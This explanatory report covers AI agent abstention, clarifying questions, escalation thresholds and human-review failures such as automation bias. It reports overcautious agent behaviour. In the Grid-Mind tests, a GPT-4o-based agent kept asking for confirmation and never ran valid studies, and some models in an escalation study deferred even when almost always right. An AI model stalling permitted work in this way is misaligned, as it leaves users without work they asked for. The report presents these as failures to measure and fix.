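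| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 372 | 93% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| 40% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, is 8.8 percentage points. A firm with enough checked cases could correct for this gap by treating a stated confidence of 80% as 70%.

Confidence scores help an agent decide when to abstain only if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. A system that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help it decide which answers to withhold. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could even be wrong every time and have no calibration error, if it gave each answer 0% confidence.

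The system in the table ranks its answers usefully, so its owner can trade coverage (the share of questions it answers) against risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

| Answer only if stated confidence is at least | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 28 | 7.0% |
| 80% | 70% | 118 | 16.9% |
| 60% | 90% | 228 | 25.3% |
| 40% | 100% | 308 | 30.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% adds 210 correct answers and 90 wrong ones. This does more good than harm if each wrong answer cancels out the benefit of one correct answer, but far more harm than good if it cancels out the benefit of nine. Real systems can achieve a better trade-off when the target is low. On competition mathematics, He and colleagues found that raising a low target removed many wrong answers and hardly any correct ones. At higher targets, the model began to lose correct answers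 too.

### Confidence signals and how they fail

The simplest signal is the confidence a model states when asked. Asking for it takes little compute and works with any model, but the number is generated text and can be as wrong as the answer. It is also often coarse. In tests by He and colleagues, a model trained with other researchers' methods to report its confidence gave only multiples of 0.1, so every threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 would let through the same answers.

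Software can instead calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) adjusted these probabilities for GPT-4o, an old model, and found that they predicted both its errors and its decisions to abstain. With no threshold in the instructions, GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%, so a firm that needs 95% confidence can't rely on that default. These probabilities are also hard to use for long answers, because a report with forty claims has no single probability of being right, and a fact that can be worded in several ways has its probability split among the different wordings.

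Kalai and colleagues observe that initial training tends to produce good calibration and that later training can worsen it. In the example they reproduce, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy more closely before reinforcement learning than afterward.

A third approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's guess at Kalai's birthday, since it gave three different dates. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On the ordinary SimpleQA questions, the reported scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the drop in wrong answers was smaller, from 30% to 20%.

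Counting agreement is harder when answers are longer than a date. Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning, so that "$2.1 billion" and "2,100 million dollars" count as the same answer. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Ten answers that all have the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If five have one meaning, three another and two a third, the entropy is about 1.03. The system abstains when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

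Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong when the model keeps making the same mistake. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, but many pairs of those answers would have matched. An agent's answers will also match if it keeps reading the same outdated database or mistaking a single affiliate's shares for the whole group's. Disagreement between answers can mislead too. If an analyst asks about "the latest quarter" and half the answers cover the second quarter and half the third, every answer may be correct for the quarter it covers. The agent should then ask which quarter the analyst wants instead of declining.

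Conformal methods are a way to set the threshold for any of these signals. They use past cases with known answers and come with a mathematical guarantee. In a common version, the firm chooses the largest share of cases, α, in which it will tolerate a wrong answer. It then looks through its n past cases for the lowest confidence threshold at which

(number of wrong answers released + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

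The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case goes wrong. With the 1,000 cases above and α at 5%, a threshold of 80% fails, because (118 + 1)/1,001 is 11.9%. A threshold of 95% passes, because (28 + 1)/1,001 is 2.9%. On average, the system will then give wrong answers in no more than 5% of new cases.

That guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the system declines. In this example, the system answers only 400 of the 1,000 cases and gets 7% of those wrong. Those 28 wrong answers are 2.8% of all cases, so the system satisfies the 5% limit even though more than 5% of its answers are wrong. The guarantee is also an average, so a system can meet it overall and still be wrong on half of a rare type of question, such as those about group holdings.

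A conformal guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, meaning that they could have come in any order from the same source. A threshold set on quarterly reports may fail on annual ones, and one set on grid data from mild weather may fail in a heat wave. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the unusual conditions that high-risk work often involves, which is where firms most want it.

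Agents that work from records can also decline whenever a required record is missing, regardless of confidence, as VeriFin does when it can't find a tagged source for an input. This is a better first rule for finance and grid work than any of the confidence signals, because software can verify that a record is missing. Confidence is still useful for questions the rule doesn't cover, such as whether the agent has understood the record it found.

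### How current models score when errors cost points

Some evaluators now penalize wrong answers. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues cites the net score in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of factual recall in fields such as business, law and engineering, uses the same principle on a scale from −100 to 100. It does not penalize declining to answer, and a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as correct ones.

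When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In later results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 33. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 56% and 55%, so the gain came from reducing wrong answers from about 40% of questions to 22%. Developers can evidently make a model guess less without giving it more knowledge.

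The current version has harder questions, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and 79% of answers correct, which implies that about 12% were wrong. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered in part. Fable's rate works out to about 57% (12 out of 21). Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters is next at 8%, which shows that a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

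Which model is best depends on the penalty for a mistake. With a penalty of 9 points, Fable's results would give it 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, worse than declining every question. Gemini 4 Carbon would score about −9 even if it got only 20% of the questions right, and well above zero at 50%. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which might have declined more often if it had been told about the 9-point penalty. But a firm that picks a model by its headline score accepts that score's one-point penalty, which is very low for work such as compliance.

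These are also tests of memory, and an agent with access to the right filings should need to guess much less often. Still, the agents in NumTrace differed widely in how often they declined to give a figure.

### Asking when the request is unclear

Kalai and colleagues leave ambiguity out of their theory. For example, a user who means landlines might ask about phones and get an accurate answer about cellphones. The error can't be detected from the question and answer alone. Their criticism of benchmark scoring still applies to clarifying questions, because most benchmarks give them no more credit than "I don't know".

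Some requests are unclear because a necessary detail is missing, and software can catch those with a simple rule. Grid-Mind, the agent that assesses new connections to a power grid, needs the connection's location, its size in megawatts, and its type, such as a load or a solar plant. Shamseldein found that it sometimes filled in a missing detail with a default, such as assuming a load, and ran the study anyway. If the default is wrong, the results apply to a different project from the one proposed.

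Shamseldein tested 15 requests that each lacked one of the three details. The agent, using DeepSeek-V3 as its model, handled only 2 correctly (13.3%), both missing the megawatts. He then removed the default and tightened a check that runs before the model receives the request, in which ordinary code asks for any required detail that is missing. The agent then handled all 15 correctly, and did so again when he reran all 50 test requests.

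The improvement is real but not surprising, since the 15 cases test for exactly what the rule does. The results on complete requests are more informative because they show failures that a test of only incomplete requests would miss. When Shamseldein gave the same agent, running on GPT-4o, eight complete requests to connect a load, it kept asking for confirmation and never ran the study, so it scored 0%. DeepSeek-V3 ran the right study for five of the eight, and for six of another eight complete requests to connect generators or batteries. Shamseldein attributes most of its failures on complete and unusual requests to the same cautious rule, which could make it demand the exact name of a test network or ask the user to confirm a type they had already given.

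A rule about missing details also doesn't catch a detail that is present but has two meanings. "COI" fills the location field and "the latest quarter" fills the period field, but both are still ambiguous. The agent has to list the plausible readings and check whether they lead to different answers. For example, "debt" may or may not include leases, but if a company has no leases, the figure is the same either way and the agent has no reason to ask. If the answers differ, the agent can ask, or it can give both figures with labels when that takes only a line.

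An agent should decide whether to ask a question by weighing how likely it is to misread the request and how much harm a misreading would do. Suppose a study of the wrong connection wastes an hour. If the agent's guess is right 80% of the time, guessing wastes 12 minutes on average, so a question that takes the user one minute is well worth asking. If the guess is right 99% of the time, guessing wastes only 36 seconds on average, which is less time than the question takes. When a misreading could put a power line out of service, the agent should ask even if its guess is right 99% of the time.

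For some requests, an agent should ask a question first and then decline if it still can't support an answer. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. A careful assistant would first ask where the user had come across the term, then look for it in that field, and decline if it found no support. It would ask first because it can't tell whether it has the evidence for an answer until it knows what the user is asking.

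Asking a question also requires someone to answer it. An analyst who is working with the agent can reply in seconds, but an agent that goes through hundreds of outage requests overnight may have nobody to ask until morning. It can set an unclear request aside and continue with the others, as long as the request reaches a person before the outage is due to start.

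## Deciding which cases go to a person

When an agent declines a case or its output fails a check, the case often goes to a person for a decision, which is called escalation. In human review, also known as human-in-the-loop, a person examines an output or proposed action before it takes effect. A firm that reviews everything loses much of the benefit of using an agent, so it has to decide which cases to send to a person.

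### Four ways to involve a person

In the strictest arrangement, a person must approve every output before it takes effect. California's grid operator handles outage requests this way. Its AI agents go through the requests overnight, but people make the final decisions. A less strict arrangement lets most outputs take effect directly and holds the rest for a person to review. An insurer might pay routine claims automatically and send unusual ones to a claims handler.

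A firm can also let the agent act without waiting for approval while a supervisor watches and can stop it. This suits slow work, such as a long document review, but a trading agent could place hundreds of orders before anyone intervened. Finally, a firm can check a sample of the agent's work afterward. This can't prevent the errors it finds, but it can reveal patterns in them, and it may be enough if somebody can still undo the damage.

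One agent can work under several of these arrangements. In IMDA's case study of Dayos, a reviewer biweekly audits a cross-section of the fully automated IT requests. For another 30% of requests, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent takes no part in the riskiest 10%.

### When review is worth its cost

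Suppose an output has a probability p of being wrong, and an error that takes effect costs L. Releasing the output without review then costs p × L on average. Review costs c, and a reviewer who catches a share d of errors misses the rest, so the average cost with review is c + (1 − d) × p × L. Review is the cheaper choice when

p > c/(d × L).

Suppose a review costs $40 and catches 80% of errors. If an error would cost $5,000, the review is worth its cost when the output has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If an error would cost $5 million, the threshold is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Few firms could show that their agent's error rate is that low, so in practice a person would review every such case under this rule.

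*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of confidence, assuming the reviewer is always right. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. If an error costs four times as much as a review, that threshold is 75%.

The rule assumes that the firm knows p, that review causes no delay or new errors, and that the loss has a price. These assumptions often fail, and each failure changes the decision differently.

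An agent's stated confidence gives only an estimate of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the average cost. If an agent overstates its chance of being right by five percentage points, an output it rates 99% likely to be right has a 6% chance of being wrong. With $5,000 at stake, a $40 review would prevent $240 of losses on average, but the rule would release the output. A firm that is unsure of p can protect itself by using the highest plausible value.

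Delay adds to the cost of review. If waiting for a reviewer costs $60 a case, c rises to $100 and the threshold for the $5,000 loss rises from 1% to 2.5%. When a power line is already overloaded, waiting may cost more than a mistaken action.

Reviewers can also turn correct outputs into wrong ones. If they do this to a share f of correct outputs, and each new error also costs L, review pays only when

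p > (c + f × L)/((d + f) × L).

With f at 0.5%, the threshold for the $5,000 loss rises only from 1% to 1.6%. For the $5 million loss, it rises from 0.001% to 0.62%, because the reviewer's mistakes cost far more than the reviewer's time. A firm can reduce the cost of these mistakes by letting reviewers block an output or send it back, but not rewrite it, because wrongly blocking a payment usually does less damage than sending it to the wrong account.

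Some losses, such as a death or a widespread blackout, have no price that a firm and its regulator would both accept. Instead of relying on the calculation, the firm then needs a fixed rule that either prohibits the action or requires a person to approve it. Dayos chose to prohibit changes to security settings. IMDA recommends human approval for final decisions in fields such as health care and law. Approval still leaves some risk, since a reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses one in five. If that is too many, the agent shouldn't take the action.

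### A day's queue

The rule can also help a firm decide how many cases to review in a day. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A detector catches 90% of the errors and also flags 6% of the correct outputs. It sends a reviewer 18 wrong outputs and about 59 correct ones, or 77 in all. The reviewer catches 80% of the 18 errors and misses 3.6 on average. Adding the two that the detector missed leaves 5.6 errors.

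| Policy | Cases reviewed | Cost at $40 each | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $0 | 20 |
| Review flagged outputs | 77 | about $3,070 | 5.6 |
| Review every output | 1,000 | $40,000 | 4 |

Reviewing the other 923 outputs would cost almost $37,000 and catch another 1.6 errors, or about $23,000 per error. That is well worth paying if an error costs $5 million, but not if it costs $5,000. Applying the rule leads to the same conclusion. About 23% of the flagged outputs are wrong, far above the 1% threshold for a $5,000 loss. Only 0.2% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, which is below that threshold but 200 times the threshold for a $5 million loss.

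In this example, more errors get past the reviewer than past the detector. 4 errors would remain with a perfect detector, compared with 2 with a perfect reviewer. The table assumes that the reviewer is equally careful under both policies, although IMDA warns that constant approval requests can cause alert fatigue.

A firm also needs enough reviewers to handle the queue. If each review takes half an hour, 77 cases take 38.5 hours, which is a full day's work for nearly five people. With only two reviewers, the firm will either build up a backlog or get hurried reviews.

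### Cases that a confidence score can miss

The detector in this example catches 90% of errors overall, but it may do much worse on some kinds of cases. Detectors that rely on confidence have particular trouble with two kinds.

An edge case is outside the conditions in which the firm tested the system. A grid agent tested on a network's normal layout might receive an outage request after a storm has taken out three lines. The agent's confidence may be as high as usual, but nobody has checked how often its confident answers are right in those conditions.

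An automated system can misjudge an unusual case. The patent document *Automated screening, remediation, and disposition of issues in energy facilities* describes models that rate workers' reports of problems at nuclear plants. One signal they use is the number of words, because a short description suggests a less serious problem. That may be true of most reports, but a worker in a hurry might describe a dangerous leak in five words.

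A case is ambiguous if competent people would disagree about it even with the same evidence. Unlike an ambiguous request, it can't be settled by asking the user what they meant. For example, two experienced compliance officers might disagree about whether partial records of a family loan adequately explain a customer's wealth. Even if an agent gives the same answer every time, that doesn't show that both officers would accept it. Such a case should go to a person, even one no more likely than the agent to be right, because the firm has to take responsibility for a judgment. To find these cases in advance, a firm can have two reviewers independently decide the same past cases and note where they differ.

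A model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy, even on ordinary test questions. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen models answer each question 20 times and used how often the answers agreed as a confidence score. The score was a useful guide to accuracy on two sets of mathematics questions. On a set of medical questions, accuracy barely changed with the score until all 20 answers agreed, and even then the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. Larger models would probably be more accurate, but a firm still has to test a confidence score on the kind of case it will handle.

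A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be close on average but far off for particular groups of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimate from how often it escalated. The average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But the estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low for some groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high for some groups of online comments.

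### Triggers other than confidence

Firms therefore also use triggers that send a case to a person regardless of the agent's confidence. Ordinary software should enforce these triggers, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to ask for approval.

The simplest trigger for human review is a limit on the payment amount, set where a review prevents as much loss on average as it costs. If an agent gets one in 1,000 payments wrong, an error loses the whole payment, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors, a $40 review pays for itself above $50,000. The limit should also apply to the total sent to one recipient, since an agent could otherwise split a large payment into several small ones.

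Irreversible actions are another trigger for human review, because checking a sample of them afterward offers little protection. IMDA's examples include permanently deleting data and making payments.

A novelty trigger is meant to catch edge cases. Software can compare each case with the range covered in testing and escalate a new type of customer or an untested network layout. It can also check for unusual behavior by the agent, such as opening a database outside its job or, in another of IMDA's examples, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Simple range checks can miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar values. For example, a power network may have ordinary demand and an ordinary number of lines out, but in an arrangement that nobody has tested.

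A case should go to a person when sources conflict and the firm hasn't specified which one takes priority. If an original filing and an amended one give different debt figures, software can follow a rule that the amendment prevails. But when two customer records list different owners for the same company and there is no such rule, the agent may confidently choose one when somebody should investigate.

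A failed check is another clear reason to send a case to a person. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, a paper on the professional services firm EY, recommends that a system withhold any factual claim it can't link to an authoritative source and pass the case to a reviewer. It also suggests deadlines. In its example for tax work, flagged outputs reach a reviewer within 12 hours.

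A fixed rule can handle some conditions without an agent or a reviewer. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of Taktile, which sells decision software to financial firms, gave an example in an interview for *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026). If a firm has a policy against approving customers whose business is in a particular country, a fixed rule can apply it more reliably than an agent.

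Every trigger lengthens the review queue, but a firm can measure whether it is worth having. If a review costs $50 and an error costs $5,000, a trigger pays for itself when more than 1% of the cases it flags are wrong. A trigger for irreversible, very costly actions can be worth keeping even if it goes months without catching an error.

### Teaching a system when to defer

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) traces research on this decision to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that could reject a case for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. This is the same as the earlier rule when the reviewer makes no errors.

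Learning to defer also considers how good the person is at each kind of case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) explains that researchers train the prediction system together with the rule for handing cases over. A case that is hard for the agent may be just as hard for the reviewer. If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors on some type of case, the threshold for a $5,000 loss rises from 1% to 8%, and the firm might do better to find a specialist.

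*Knowing When to Ask for Help* uses a stronger model as the expert and lets the weaker one hand over partway through an answer. Using a model as the expert saves reviewers' time, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the weaker one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) distributes cases among several experts, each with a limited workload. A system needs data to learn how good each expert is, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to limit how often the system must consult experts during training.

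Saketos and colleagues also account for the queue of cases waiting for expert review. Their main simulations assign a penalty of 1 to an error, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting case. A question arrives every round, but the experts complete a review in 35% of rounds on average. If every review were immediate, the best policy would be to send a question to an expert whenever the model had less than a 75% chance of being right. With the slower reviews, the paper's formula gives a threshold of at most about 69%, which falls as the queue grows.

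This policy minimizes the total cost in the model, but it would be troubling in high-risk work because the system would release answers on a busy day that it would have sent to an expert on a quiet one. Grid operators, for example, may be busiest in a heat wave, when errors are most dangerous. A firm could set a maximum error probability that applies however long the queue is, and bring in more reviewers or postpone cases when the current reviewers can't keep up. The model also assumes that experts are always right, which makes deferral look better than it would be in practice.

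A system that defers only some cases has trouble learning from its mistakes, because it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be correct, the system may start to release every answer at that level and never get the feedback that would show many are wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy estimate consistent with the evidence, so that the system keeps deferring until enough reviewed answers have been correct. On the medical questions, a policy that ignored the problem and treated the agreement score as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of their best learning method.

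Firms can address the same problem by reviewing a random sample of the outputs they would otherwise release. The sample has to be fairly large when errors are rare. In the earlier queue, a daily sample of 50 of the 923 unflagged outputs would include at least one of the two errors only about one day in ten. The firm would have to combine many days' results to estimate the error rate.

### Leaving the choice to the language model

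A firm could instead let the agent's language model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models made this choice on four main tasks, including loan approval. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that type of case, asked for a prediction, and then asked whether to act on it or escalate.

The models behaved very differently when given similar information. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. Two other models had an estimated halfway point above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the rule was almost always right. A firm that switched models could therefore send its reviewers too many cases or almost none, even if it kept the same instructions.

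Models made the cheaper choice more often when told the costs of errors and escalation, especially when they also had more time to reason. When an error cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice in 64.7% of cases without this information, 75.8% with it, and 87.1% with both the information and more reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the corresponding figures were 62.0%, 63.9% and 78.8%.

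DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B to work out the expected cost step by step. The model made the right choice almost every time, including on a task left out of its training, but its score fell to about 84% when they withheld the accuracy figure and it made one up. This suggests that estimating p is the hard part. Once a firm has a good estimate, a line of code can compare it with the threshold, so there is little reason to leave that step to a language model.

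None of the eight models is among the strongest available today. In the study, an answer was "correct" if it matched a recorded human decision. On loans, for example, a model was wrong if it disagreed with the lender, who might have been wrong about whether the borrower would repay.

### Escalation at a bank and at nuclear plants

Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, requires a person to approve every memo its AI agents draft on the source of a customer's wealth, according to IMDA's case study. The agents read documents such as tax submissions, company reports and property records, and draft the memo according to the bank's guidelines. Once the agents have assessed the documents, a person checks their work, which can catch a misread income figure before it affects the rest of the memo. Designated reviewers then validate and approve the final memo. The agents can't start work on their own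 or decide whether to accept a customer.

Other financial firms let some cases through without review. According to Wehmeyer, banks and insurers often begin by automating a narrow group of simple cases, then expand it as the agent proves accurate. He warns that the share of cases handled automatically can rise while the system approves bad loans or pays claims it shouldn't. He recommends also tracking approval rates and how often a person corrects the agent, known as the override rate. A low override rate may mean either that the agent is accurate or that reviewers approve whatever they see.

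Utilities face a similar problem with condition reports, in which nuclear plant workers record anything from a cracked sidewalk to a serious equipment fault. *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, from the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, puts the number at 10,000 or more a year at a typical plant. Senior staff from several disciplines screen the reports, and their judgments can vary with experience. Xcel Nuclear developed machine-learning models to help with the screening. The models are narrower than language-model agents, but the utility still has to decide which of their ratings a person should check.

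Most utilities still screened the reports by hand in 2022, when the Electric Power Research Institute published *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry*. Automation has spread since. The consultancy ScottMadden has tracked more than 60 AI deployments across US nuclear plants, including some in this area, but about 60% of the deployments are in use and have no measured operating benefit.

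The patent document describes models that can rate a condition as a high safety risk, a low safety risk or "uncertain", and that attach a confidence value. In the main version, the software then makes a recommendation and waits for a person's instruction before acting.

A plant might want people to check even the reports that a model classifies as harmless. In an example from Idaho National Laboratory (2024), human screeners and a model each classified 1,945 reports by whether they described a "condition adverse to quality", meaning a problem that could affect safety or reliable operation. Their classifications matched for 89% of the reports, but of the 677 conditions that people considered adverse, the model classified 199 as not adverse. If the plant had closed every report that the model classified as not adverse, 14% of the closed reports would have described problems that its staff considered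 adverse. By the earlier rule, checking those reports with a $40 review that catches 80% of errors would save money if a missed problem cost more than about $360.

Some of the 199 may have been ambiguous cases rather than model errors, since human screeners also disagree. A second group of screeners could help separate the ambiguous cases from the errors by classifying the same reports without seeing the first group's answers.

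AI can also shorten each review rather than reduce the number of reviews. In inspections of reactor vessel heads, an analyst needs about 90 minutes to review the data for one penetration (an opening in the head). EPRI Journal (2025) describes using AI to direct the analyst's attention. Halving the time would roughly halve both c and the error probability above which a review is worthwhile, as long as the analyst still notices faults the software hasn't highlighted.

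## What human reviewers catch and miss

Firms often rely on human review to make a risky use of AI safe, expecting a competent reviewer to stop the errors that matter. This works only if the reviewer can see the error, has the time and skill to look for it, isn't swayed by the agent's answer, and has the authority to reject it.

Bank leaders have begun to worry about "automation complacency", in which bored staff miss the mistakes of a model that is usually right (Crosman, 2026, *Another potential AI problem*). *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) covers a related concern that AI programs reinforce bad decisions and reduce diversity of thought. In a survey of executives described in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% said that AI errors had reached a board or an outside audience. That figure leaves out the errors that reviewers stopped,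 so it doesn't show how often review fails.

### Errors that are hard to see

A false claim can look exactly like a true one. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* describes a report for the Australian government that cited nonexistent studies and misquoted a judge. An expert in welfare law noticed the errors after it was published. Anyone could have looked up the references, but nothing about how they looked would have prompted a reviewer to do so.

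One remedy is to show the source beside each claim, such as the table cell that a number came from. Analysts in the FinGround pilot preferred this to a paragraph citation, though that doesn't show that they caught more errors. The closest evidence comes from factories and medicine. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) compared AI that explains its verdicts with AI that gives only the verdict. Factory workers made 9,600 assessments of electronic products, and radiologists made 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays. Both groups did better with the explanations, and the factory workers' median error rate was a fifth of the rate without them.

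Explanations can also increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Their effect also depends on the type of error. *Credit where credit is due*, from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, tested whether consumers could spot errors in automated credit decisions. Listing the data the system had used made incorrect inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic, according to AFIA's summary, *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*.

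Showing the source cell makes it easy to check whether the digits match, but it can also lead a reviewer to approve a wrong answer. When GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 group held 256 Take-Two shares, the source cell contained 256. A reviewer would have needed to see the rows for all three filers to notice the mistake. For totals, rankings and claims that a search found nothing, the display should also show what the agent searched and which records it left out.

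### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, as when a compliance officer approves a memo with a misread income figure. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine's output didn't include the problem, as when the officer overlooks a suspicious payment because the memo doesn't mention it.

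In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested experts on errors that were easy to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with its five answers already marked right or wrong and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The correct score was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers randomly labeled the proposed score as coming from either a colleague or an AI system.

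When the proposed score was too low, the teachers' own scores were off by an average of 1.4 points if the proposed score was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap between the two groups at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed score was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

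The remaining error is more worrying than the effect of the label. The proposed score was three points off, and the teachers' scores were still off by about half to two-thirds of that on average, whoever they thought had proposed it. The teachers had little at stake, and some may have made allowances that the answer key didn't cover. Still, the result suggests that seeing any proposed answer can pull a reviewer toward it. Choosing reviewers who are confident with technology may not help. The AI label had a larger estimated effect on teachers with that confidence, though the differences between groups of teachers were uncertain.

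Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar problem with reasoning puzzles. They gave 359 people seven puzzles and let 238 of them consult a chatbot, which was set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

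That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The faulty chatbot gave each puzzle's tempting wrong answer, which many people would have chosen anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it includes people who had access to the chatbot but didn't consult it.

Wrong suggestions can sway specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of these gaps may be due to correct suggestions improving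 the ratings. Reviewers would come to trust an agent in daily use in the same way, but over thousands of correct answers instead of ten.

Other studies of professionals found less bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three of the nine had experts do a task from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. Results from puzzles or online workers may therefore exaggerate how readily an accountant would accept a wrong figure, but the mammogram study shows that expertise doesn't reliably prevent automation bias.

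Direct evidence from finance is mixed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. That study concerned bias in hiring and lending, which may be harder to detect in a single case than a false number. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), bankers at a large German savings bank reviewed a model's investment advice and had the final say. They changed the advice considerably, but its average quality stayed about the same.

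Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer prevents it from influencing their initial decision, and earlier experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. For a long memo, reviewers would have to redo much of the agent's work. A firm could instead have them look up and record the two or three most important figures before opening the agent's draft. Software should save those figures before showing the draft, so that reviewers can't change them to match.

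Rewards and feedback also help. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even then, people got only 45.5% of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without it. Feedback is harder to provide in compliance work because the correct answer may take months to emerge.

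Warning reviewers about AI errors takes less effort, but the evidence that it helps is weaker. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than finding a specific error in the document under review.

### Rare errors and tired reviewers

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as they should be with a good agent. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this effect in 2005 with experiments in which people searched for a target in images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, people missed four times as large a share of targets when 1% of images contained one as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual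 search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and that training doesn't remove it.

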